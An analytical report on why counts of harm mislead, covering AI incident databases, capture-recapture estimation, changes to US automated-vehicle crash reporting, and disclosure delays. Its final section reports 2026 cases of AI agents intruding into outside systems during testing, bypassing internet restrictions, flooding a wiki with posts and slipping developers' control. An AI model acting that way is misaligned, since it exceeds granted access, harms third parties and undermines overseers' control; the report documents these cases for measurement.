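Different kinds of harm have very different chances of passing all six filters. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal crash of a self-driving car, which a regulator investigates, with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If such a crash has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a wrongly refused loan has a 40% chance, about 53% of the crashes reach the database but only 0.4% of the refused loans do. Equal numbers of each in the database would then mean that about 130 loans had been wrongly refused for every crash.

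Lack of disclosure especially limits what the databases record, because the organisations that know most about an incident seldom publicise it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The company involved had reported the incident in only 33 cases (1.7%), though these filings are for investors and a company may disclose an incident elsewhere. The AIID also records official responses from developers and from organisations that use their systems. Richards and colleagues found responses for 5.8% of new incidents since the AIID began recording them.

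New reporting laws will not necessarily help outsiders. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it gives the authorities no mandate to combine or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it also creates no duty to inform the public. An incident can therefore be reported to a government and still be missing from all three databases.

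### English-language news and a few busy submitters

All three databases depend heavily on news in English. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the platform's volume is more than 150,000 English articles a day. The databases also contain some incidents from news in other languages. The OECD's monitor has an entry on Meta's data collection based on Greek articles, and some AIID contributors use Google Translate to search foreign news. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that English-language cases are overrepresented, as do Allmendinger and colleagues.

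It is hard to say how much news coverage skews the counts. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings. Journalists cover these companies more than a small firm in Brazil, but their products also have far more users, so they would probably lead even a complete list of incidents. The matching also excluded companies that do not file with the US securities regulator.

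The AIID also depends on a small number of people. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, an average of 40 each. But Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted one, and that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database.

The yearly count can therefore rise because an editor has more time, or fall because one leaves. In March 2025 the database had about five reports per incident on average, so a widely covered event would probably be added even without any particular submitter, but an event that appeared in only one local article might not. If a busy submitter stops, the database misses obscure incidents first, and its contents shift further towards famous companies and dramatic harm.

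Analysts could check whether turnover among submitters affects the yearly count by publishing two versions, one for all submitters and one for those active throughout the period. If only the first count rises, turnover may explain the change. This check works less well for incidents that several people submit, because the database may credit only the first submitter.

Software collects the entries in the OECD's monitor, so the monitor does not have this weakness. It depends instead on one news platform and on the models that classify the events. If the OECD replaced either model, the count could change without any change in the news.

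### More attention and less novelty

The number of recorded incidents rises as AI gets more attention and falls as AI becomes more familiar. Attention tends to grow with use, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that incidents would then appear to increase with use even if the true number stayed the same.

News coverage of a type of AI failure falls as the failure becomes familiar, even while coverage of AI as a whole rises. A chatbot that invented a refund policy could make headlines in 2022, but a newspaper is unlikely to report the thousandth such case.

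The loss of routine cases also affects how severe incidents appear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the worst incidents as becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. News coverage could account for part of this pattern. If editors stop printing minor cases, the average recorded incident becomes more severe even if the incidents themselves haven't changed. This selection explains a higher average better than it explains a new maximum, because a death linked to a chatbot would have been news in 2022 too.

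*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tentatively suggests that the loss of routine cases outweighs the growth in attention, and its data weakly support this. Between 2023 and 2025, AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled, while lawsuits over such systems roughly tripled. Courts record a suit whether or not journalists report it, so the slower growth of the AIID could mean that its coverage fell. But lawyers may also have become more willing to sue over AI, and many of the suits concern copyright, which the AIID may treat differently.

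A more direct test would track one type of event that is fully listed elsewhere. For example, an analyst could check what share of each year's lawsuits alleging physical harm from a chatbot appears in the AIID. If the share fell from 60% to 30%, coverage of these cases would have halved. The test would still not show the trend for harm that never reaches a court.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and classifies each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Because the shares add up to 100%, a theme's share can decline even as its number of incidents rises, if another theme grows faster.

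### From a count to harm per use

The number of recorded incidents depends on the amount of use, the harm per use, and coverage, so the 55% rise in the *AI Index Report* could reflect very different changes in harm per use. If use tripled between 2024 and 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, and coverage stayed the same, the 55% rise would mean that harm per use fell by about half.

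| Change in coverage | Change in true incidents | Change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by half | +4% | −65% |
| Stayed the same | +55% | −48% |
| Halved | +211% | +4% |
| Fell to a quarter | +521% | +107% |

To calculate harm per use, an analyst needs a denominator that matches the harm. This might be miles driven for crashes, conversations in which someone asks for advice for bad advice, and applications that an AI system assesses for biased hiring. The denominator must cover the same countries, systems and dates as the incidents. The number of users is a poor substitute because one person may use a chatbot once a month and another all day.

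The AIID's total of 362 combines crashes, deepfakes, wrongful arrests and chatbot errors, so no single denominator fits it. Calculating rates would require a separate count and measure of use for each kind of harm. Companies have much of this information but seldom publish it, and for deliberate harm it may not exist. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

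*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tried to compensate for the lack of data by combining several series. Its incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

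With any single series left out, the 2025 ratio was still between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, so no one series produced the decline. But all the public series could share the same bias. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell further, to 8.7% of the 2023 level. Falling coverage alone could explain that drop if the share of events passing each of the six filters had gone from 60% to 40%, since (40/60)⁶ is about 8.8%. A decline that steep at every filter in two years seems unlikely, but a milder one could account for part of the apparent improvement.

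The choice of series also matters. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. These actions partly reflect how hard OpenAI looks for violations, so better detection could hide a real improvement. The report's lead author works at a company that insures AI, and the report calls the evidence directional and not definitive.

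A narrower question allows a better denominator, but the answer can remain uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations about self-harm from ChatGPT's user numbers, OpenAI's share of web traffic and the company's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in use, they found a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trends were too flat to classify.

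### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Capture–recapture can estimate coverage from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count fish by marking a first catch, releasing it and checking what share of a second catch carries the mark. Epidemiologists use lists of patients in the same way. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that applied the method to tuberculosis, HIV and cases missing from a cancer registry.

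Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 150, and 60 appear in both. Together they hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents. Database A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If B's incidents are typical of all incidents, A also contains 40% of the total, which must be 200/0.4 = 500. In general:

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

The databases therefore missed an estimated 210 of about 500 incidents, for a combined coverage of 58%. Because the counts are small, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 420 to 580.

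The method assumes that both databases cover the same events and that analysts match their entries correctly, which is difficult with news reports. If an analyst failed to match 15 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 500 to 667. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. This is sensible for building a dataset, but it would tend to make a capture–recapture estimate too high.

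The most doubtful assumption is that an incident's presence in A says nothing about its chance of being in B. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on largely the same sources. Suppose there are really 1,000 incidents, and newspapers cover 100 of them prominently:

| Incidents | True number | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
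| Obscure | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is again 500, half the true number. Both databases tend to find the prominent incidents, which makes the overlap large and their coverage look better than it is. If the analyst can tell prominent incidents from obscure ones, estimating each group separately corrects this, giving 80 × 60/48 = 100 prominent incidents and 120 × 90/12 = 900 obscure ones. But incidents that no newspaper covers have no chance of entering either database, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many there are.

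An analyst can also test how much the dependence matters. The basic method estimates the unrecorded incidents as:

(only in A × only in B) / in both = 140 × 90/60 = 210

Let θ be the odds that an incident in A is also in B, divided by the odds that an incident outside A is in B. The number of unrecorded incidents is then 210 × θ. If θ is 2, there are 710 incidents in all, and if θ is 4, there are 1,130. In the example with 1,000 incidents, θ is about 3.4. The counts from two databases aren't enough to determine θ.

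### What a third source adds

A third list can reveal the dependence if it does not rely on the news. Suppose a regulator's complaint file, C, contains 20% of the prominent incidents and 20% of the obscure ones, or 200 in all. It shares 40 with A and 30 with B, and 12 incidents are in all three. Each pair of lists gives its own estimate:

| Pair | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 × 150/60 | 500 |
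| A and C | 200 × 200/40 | 1,000 |
| B and C | 150 × 200/30 | 1,000 |

The disagreement suggests that A and B are not independent. A standard three-list model allows for dependence within each pair and estimates the incidents missing from every list as:

(in all three × only in A × only in B × only in C) / (in A and B only × in A and C only × in B and C only)

The estimated number of incidents in none of the three lists is (12 × 112 × 72 × 142)/(48 × 28 × 18) = 568. Adding the 432 incidents in at least one list gives the correct total of 1,000. The model assumes that the link between any two lists is as strong among incidents in the third list as among those not in it. This holds here because inclusion in C does not depend on news coverage.

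A third database that draws on the same newspapers is much less useful. Suppose C has the same chances of finding prominent and obscure incidents as A. It again holds 200 incidents, but shares 80 with A and 60 with B, and 40 are in all three. Every pair gives an estimate of 500, and this agreement seems to confirm the figure. The three-list formula gives 2,140, more than twice the true number. Analysts using the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor would be closer to this case than to the one with a complaint file.

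Aviation researchers ran into an extreme form of the problem. They had planned to use capture–recapture with two global accident lists for *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges accident records from many countries, but dropped the plan because the corpus had already absorbed both lists. The overlap would have shown only that one computer system had read two files, and they concluded that modelling the dependence could not fix this. AI incident databases may have a mild version of the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues could match some records across databases by a shared AIID identifier, which suggests that one database had drawn on or linked to another.

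No published study appears to have applied capture–recapture to AI incidents. The method requires matching incidents across databases, which is now partly done, but published totals usually leave out the overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,331 incidents involving children after removing duplicates, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Because each incident appears under only one source, readers can't tell how many the databases shared. To use capture–recapture, an analyst would have to record every database that includes each incident and add a list that doesn't depend on the press, such as court records or complaints to a regulator.

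## Crash reports for automated driving: a legal duty whose rules changed

In the United States, companies have a legal duty to report crashes that involve automated driving, so this record depends far less on journalists than the voluntary incident databases do. But in June 2025 the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), narrowed the range of crashes they must report. National counts from before and after that change are therefore not directly comparable, and the older reports often lack the details an analyst would need to adjust for it.

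### What companies have to report

The duty began with NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. A crash can be reportable if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA wanted early warning of defects because manufacturers had reported crashes late or inconsistently.

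NHTSA sent the order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and a first amendment that August made no substantive changes. A second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023. Its main changes included a new five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and a revised definition of an "engaged" system, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

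NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) caused the larger break when it took effect on 16 June 2025. In the table, "vulnerable road users" are mainly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, automated driving | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away or any involvement of a vulnerable road user | The same, but a vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user |
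| Other crashes, automated driving | Any damage or injury | Damage above $1,000, or any damage if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Driver assistance | The same list as for serious crashes above | The new list, without tow-aways |
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, or five days for crashes with only a tow-away or airbag deployment | Five days |
| Deadline for other crashes | The 15th of the next month | The 15th of the next month |
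| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | All report | One reports, unless others have different information |
| Nothing to report that month | The company confirms this | The company files nothing |

Suppose a driver bumps into a robotaxi waiting at a red light and causes $600 of damage. The old rule required the robotaxi's operator to report this, but the new one doesn't. If the robotaxi had bumped into the other car, the operator would still have to report it.

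Manufacturers also no longer have to report some more serious crashes involving driver assistance. If a car swerves to avoid a cyclist, hits a lamppost and needs a tow truck, the manufacturer must report the crash only if an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital. Under the old rule, either the tow or the cyclist's involvement was enough to require a report.

In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the amended order unchanged. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley notes that the regulation may widen the reporting requirements.

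There may also be a smaller disruption in the data in spring 2026. Under US law, no one has to answer a federal request for information that lacks valid approval from the government's budget office. NHTSA received a three-year approval in March 2023 and was seeking to reinstate it in May 2026. Its published data continue to 15 May, but analysts should check whether some companies reported less that spring.

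### The effect on the counts

The national count rose despite the narrower rule. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes involving automated driving in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90%. The old rule applied throughout 2024 and for the first five and a half months of 2025, and the new rule applied for the rest of the year.

The rule change makes this increase look smaller than it was. Suppose half of the 1,021 crashes happened after the change, and the new rule excluded a third of the crashes that companies would have reported under the old one. Under the old rule, companies would then have reported about 1,276 crashes for 2025, or 2.4 times the 2024 figure instead of 1.9 times.

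To estimate risk, an analyst also needs the number of miles driven, which the order does not require companies to report. An industry association estimated that automated vehicles had driven 44 million miles in the United States by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. If the miles were spread evenly between those dates, the vehicles drove roughly 55 million miles in 2024 and had about 10 reported crashes per million miles.

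*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis in four metropolitan areas after the change, between June 2025 and April 2026. The robotaxis drove about 116 million miles in that period, so the rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles, a little over half the 2024 rate.

The difference between the two rates can't be attributed to the new rule alone, because the first covers the whole industry, including test vehicles with drivers, while the second covers only Waymo's driverless service. Waymo's software may also have improved. Its rate varies by city, from 2.9 in Phoenix to 7.0 in San Francisco and 10.2 in Austin, so a shift in miles between cities would change the overall rate. These city rates are rough because the paper divided the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's cumulative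 total. This assigns too few recent miles to newer markets such as Austin and makes their crash rates look too high.

NHTSA also changed how it classifies crashes in its charts. It used to count a crash under automated driving if the company had reported that the vehicle was equipped with such a system. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it now classifies crashes by the system that was on before the crash, because companies had sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance. The charts leave out crashes for which the company did not specify the system. Differences between totals in the old and new charts therefore reflect the change in classification as well as the change in the reporting rule.

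### Recounting old crashes under the new rule

An analyst can repair a break in a series by applying one definition to both periods. Here it has to be the new definition, because companies no longer report many of the crashes that the old one covered. NHTSA publishes the old and new reports in separate files, with an identifier that helps match reports of the same crash. After merging the matching reports, the analyst can keep only the serious crashes and those in which the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something.

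The difficult cases are minor crashes in which another vehicle struck the automated one, since these count only if the damage exceeded $1,000. The companies' written descriptions often don't show whether it did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the crashes of automated vehicles with those of human drivers, treats "both vehicles sustained damage" as a stock phrase that doesn't indicate how bad the damage was.

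The paper also disregards damage limited to cameras and other exposed sensors, since it indicates little about the force of a crash. Under NHTSA's rule, however, a broken sensor can push the damage from a light bump over $1,000. A company with costly sensors may therefore have to report more crashes than one with cheap cameras, even if their vehicles are equally safe.

In this invented example, companies filed 1,000 reports in the last year of the old rule. After the analyst merges duplicates, 900 crashes remain:

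| Type of crash | Crashes | Reportable under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 250 | Yes |
| Minor, automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 300 | Yes |
| Minor, another vehicle struck it, damage above $1,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Minor, another vehicle struck it, damage of $1,000 or less | 100 | No |
| Minor, another vehicle struck it, cost of damage unclear | 200 | Unknown |

The new rule would have covered between 600 and 800 of these crashes. If companies report 900 distinct crashes in the following year, the raw number of reports falls by 10%, from 1,000 to 900. When the new rule is applied to both years, however, the number of crashes it covers rises by between 12.5% and 50%, so the apparent decline is false.

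Analysts can avoid the problem of the $1,000 threshold by counting only crashes with an airbag deployment or hospital treatment, which companies had to report under both rules. This leaves fewer crashes, so chance affects the trend more. Tow-aways are less suitable, even though the rule for automated driving still includes them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that operators may tow an automated vehicle because a sensor is out of adjustment or company policy forbids it to continue, so a change in towing policy could look like a change in safety.

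### Estimating a ratio from an overlap

If an analyst can't recount the old records, a period in which both rules applied can provide a conversion factor:

comparable old count = old count × r

Here r is the number of crashes reportable under the new rule divided by the number reportable under the old rule, for the same vehicles and dates. NHTSA's data can't provide this ratio, because the new rule replaced the old one on the day it took effect.

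California asks for reports of property damage of any amount, much as NHTSA originally did, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. For companies that file with both California and NHTSA, an analyst could check how many crashes reported to the state after June 2025 also appear in the federal data.

Suppose 120 of 200 crashes reported before the change meet the new rule's criteria. The ratio is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67. A pre-change total of 1,000 crashes therefore corresponds to about 600 under the new rule, or between 530 and 670 after allowing for random error in the ratio.

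This conversion assumes that the mix of crashes was the same in the other places and years. If robotaxis in San Francisco spend more time stuck in traffic than those in Phoenix, other drivers may bump into them more often, and a ratio from California would remove too many crashes from the Arizona count. Separate ratios for each company and type of road would reduce this error, but each would be based on fewer crashes.

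Companies can adjust their own crash data for the rule change more accurately than outsiders can because they have the repair bills. Waymo (2025) combines NHTSA's old and new files in its published safety data and explains in separate notes how it handled the amendment. Waymo also publishes its mileage, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Other companies don't have to combine the files or publish their mileage.

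### When a company leaves the record

A change in the reporting rule removes some crashes from the record without changing the number of miles driven. But when a company stops driving, its crashes and miles both end, so no data are missing and a conversion factor would be the wrong correction.

The industry's average crash rate can change when a company closes. Suppose company A drives 10 million miles a year with 5 crashes per million, and company B drives 5 million with 15 per million. Together they have 125 crashes, or 8.3 per million miles. If B closes, the average falls to 5. The roads are safer without B's fleet, but A's technology hasn't improved. To measure changes in the technology, an analyst should follow only companies active throughout the period, or report each company separately.

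NHTSA's list of companies bound by the second amendment to its crash-reporting order includes Apple, Cruise and Ghost Autonomy. The list for the third amendment omits all three and adds newcomers such as Avride and Bot Auto. Cruise's owner, General Motors, closed its robotaxi business after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian, so Cruise's exit was at least partly related to safety.

Companies can also drop out of a dataset because they succeed. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, which occur when the system fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Commercial driverless service doesn't count as testing, so a company's most mature vehicles leave the data when they start carrying paying passengers. The average for the remaining vehicles may then get worse while the industry improves. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*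 (2026) distinguishes disengagements from the crashes that NHTSA records. A company can reduce its disengagements by choosing easier roads, without improving its software.

When a company stops filing reports, it is now harder to tell whether it has left the field or failed to report. Before June 2025, every company had to file with NHTSA each month, even if only to confirm that it had no new crashes, so a month without a filing meant that the company had missed its deadline. NHTSA amended the rule to remove these confirmations and save paperwork. A month without a filing can now also mean that the company had no crashes or did no driving.

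### Tesla's reports

Crash reporting is much more uneven for driver assistance than for automated driving. Private owners drive most cars with driver assistance, and a manufacturer with little remote access to a car's data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes. If one manufacturer detects 90 and the other 20, the first manufacturer's cars will look more than four times as dangerous because it monitors them better.

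Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, relaying a December 2024 Reuters story, put Tesla's total at more than 1,500 reported crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in NHTSA's data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with advanced driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data in real time. Both could inflate Tesla's share of reported crashes. People close to Tesla's executives said the company considered the data misleading for consumers.

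Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description. In 2025, Tesla used this option to withhold descriptions of its robotaxi crashes. If every company in the invented recount above withheld its descriptions, the cost of damage would be unclear in all 350 minor crashes in which another vehicle struck the automated one. The bounds would widen from 600–800 crashes to 550–900, and the analyst could no longer rule out that the number of crashes had stayed the same.

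Late reports are another problem. *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) records an inquiry that NHTSA opened on 19 August 2025 into Tesla's compliance with the order. Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes. If reports that late are common, a fall in the number of reports for the newest months may reflect reporting delay rather than the new rule.

Tesla also publishes quarterly safety figures, which give the miles driven per crash with driver assistance on. For years, it counted a crash if the system was on within five seconds of the impact and an airbag or similar restraint deployed. NHTSA uses a 30-second window and includes crashes that send someone to hospital without triggering an airbag. Tesla's figures include the mileage that NHTSA's lack, but they can't fill a gap in NHTSA's series because the two define a crash differently.

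### Less paperwork, fewer minor crashes

NHTSA based the change on its experience reading these reports since 2021 and on public comments. It concluded that minor collisions were less likely to reveal a defect, and that it could use its staff better on serious ones. It expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the previous rules. NHTSA intended the $1,000 threshold mainly to filter out cases in which another vehicle had hit a stationary automated one.

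According to Engadget, a transition team for President-elect Trump called the data collection "excessive" and recommended repealing the order. NHTSA kept the order, and in 2026 it rejected a commenter's proposal to exempt driver assistance. It also refused an industry group's request to count the five-day deadline in business days.

Consumer groups were relieved that the order survived but criticised the cuts to it. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025), Consumer Reports objected that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to report crashes. In response to later calls for independent checks, NHTSA said that such checks would delay the first warning of a crash and that it already compares companies' reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

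Some commenters also asked NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency declined because the order was not designed for comparing technologies, and said it could request mileage in individual investigations. This is reasonable for a system meant to find defects. But IIHS describes the order as the only national source of data on crashes of self-driving vehicles, so researchers also use it to estimate crash rates.

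NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it could make trends harder to compare with earlier versions of the order. It could also have kept the crash count comparable by asking each company for its monthly miles driven and the monthly number of minor crashes that no longer need a full report. Analysts could then have continued the old series without companies having to write descriptions of those crashes.

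## Intrusions by AI agents in 2026: disclosure after weeks or months

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, repeatedly entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. The public often learned of these intrusions months later, so any monthly count is too low for the most recent months. A robotaxi company must report a serious crash to NHTSA within five days, but there is no comparable practice for AI agents.

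### The cases that became public

The table lists unauthorised access to outside systems that became public in 2026. A dash marks a missing date.

| Developer and system | Event | Developer knew | Public | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before it became public | 4 September | Outside researchers |
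| Google | May | – | About 19 September | The press |
| OpenAI, use of an exposed access key | By 25 May | 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | By 24 September | The Australian government |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | – | – | By 10 September | Anthropic |
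| OpenAI, the software repository RubyGems | – | – | By 16 September | Third parties |
| OpenAI, an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | OpenAI |

Outsiders first disclosed half of these cases, including four of OpenAI's six. Hugging Face announced the July attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later. Anthropic found its first three cases itself. The earliest dated to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the fourth.

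The Medicare case has the best-documented dates, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. That was 83 days after the intrusion in Australian time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 because it starts from the American date. The government, not OpenAI, then made the case public, as Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its review had also found activity affecting three other Australian bodies, though OpenAI found that one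 of them was not compromised, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

Not everyone would count the German wiki case as an intrusion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the posts because they were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

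Many other cases are probably missing from the table. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, at most about a third of the alleged total. Losing control of an agent does not always mean that it broke into something, and no court has tested the allegations. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Other companies may also disclose more incidents. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and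 security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

### Why the latest months look quiet

An analyst counting intrusions by month on 31 July would have known about Hugging Face and about Anthropic's first three cases, but not about Google's case from May or the Australian cases from June. Those were public by the end of September, so the counts for May and June rose long after those months had ended.

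No intrusion in the table has a known date in August, but this is weak evidence that August was quiet. The Medicare case took 97 days to become public. With the same delay, an intrusion on 15 August would not have become public until 20 November.

The first cases disclosed from any month are also unlikely to be typical. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and announced it within days. An intrusion that the target doesn't notice stays unknown until the developer or someone else finds it, so records for the most recent months contain mostly conspicuous intrusions.

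### Correcting for the delay

If analysts know how quickly incidents usually become public, they can estimate how many are still missing. Let F(d) be the share of incidents that become public within d months. For a month that ended recently enough that its incidents have had only d months to appear:

estimated total = incidents known so far / F(d)

If a quarter of incidents become public within one month, 5 known incidents from the latest month suggest about 5/0.25 = 20.

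In the next invented example, 20 incidents occur every month. Five of them become public that same month, and five more in each of the next three months. The analyst counts the public incidents at the end of April.

| Month of event | Public in 1st month | Public in 2nd month | Public in 3rd month | Public in 4th month | Public so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| February | 5 | 5 | 5 | not yet | 15 |
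| March | 5 | 5 | not yet | not yet | 10 |
| April | 5 | not yet | not yet | not yet | 5 |

The last column falls by three quarters, although the underlying number is the same every month. Dividing the column's entries by 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% respectively gives 20 for each month.

The correction matters most for April and is also least certain for that month. Each additional known incident from April raises the estimate by four. If incidents occur independently, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 20 runs from about 6 to 47, even if the analyst knows F(d) exactly.

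### The slowest disclosures have not happened yet

Analysts usually have to estimate F(d) from incidents that are already public, which makes disclosure look faster than it is. Of the 50 public incidents in the table, 20 (40%) became public in their first month. Dividing April's 5 incidents by 40% gives an estimated total of 12.5 for that month, which is too low. The average delay is also too short, at 2 months instead of 2.5, because most of the slow disclosures from February, March and April are still to come. The mean delay of 170 days that Abraham and colleagues found for autonomous vehicles could be too low for the same reason.

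Statisticians call such data right-truncated because an incident enters the record only if its disclosure delay is shorter than the time between the event and the count.

The remedy is to use only months that are old enough to show the delay in question, starting with the longest. Epidemiologists used this approach in the 1980s to study AIDS, because people infected through blood transfusions entered the data only after they had fallen ill. In the example it takes three steps:

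1. Only January is old enough to show a fourth month. Of its 20 incidents, 15 were public within three months, a share of 0.75.
2. In January and February together, 30 incidents were public within three months, and 20 of these within two, a share of 0.67.
3. In January, February and March together, 30 incidents were public within two months, and 15 of these within one, a share of 0.5.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.25, the correct value. In general:

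F(d) = (1 − r(d+1)) × (1 − r(d+2)) × … × (1 − r(m))

Here m is the longest delay the data can show. The analyst calculates r(k) as the share of incidents public within k months that first became public in the k-th month, using only incidents from months old enough to show a delay of k months.

This method can't detect delays longer than m. Suppose each month had 25 incidents, and 5 of them always took more than four months to appear. The table would look the same, but the right estimate for April would be 25 instead of 20. For the same reason, the method can't detect incidents that a developer never discloses. The figure of more than 80 came from the state's investigation and could not have been calculated from the dates of OpenAI's 27 public incidents.

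The method also assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same, and in 2026 it probably changed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old training and evaluation runs, which revealed earlier cases. It also began to disclose some new ones quickly. OpenAI reported the chatbot incident of 20 September within days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If half of incidents now become public within a month, 5 known incidents suggest a total of 10, but using the old share of a quarter would give an estimate of 20.

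The real table has ten rows, which is too few for any of this analysis. Only three of them give an exact date for the event, and the table combines companies with different disclosure practices.

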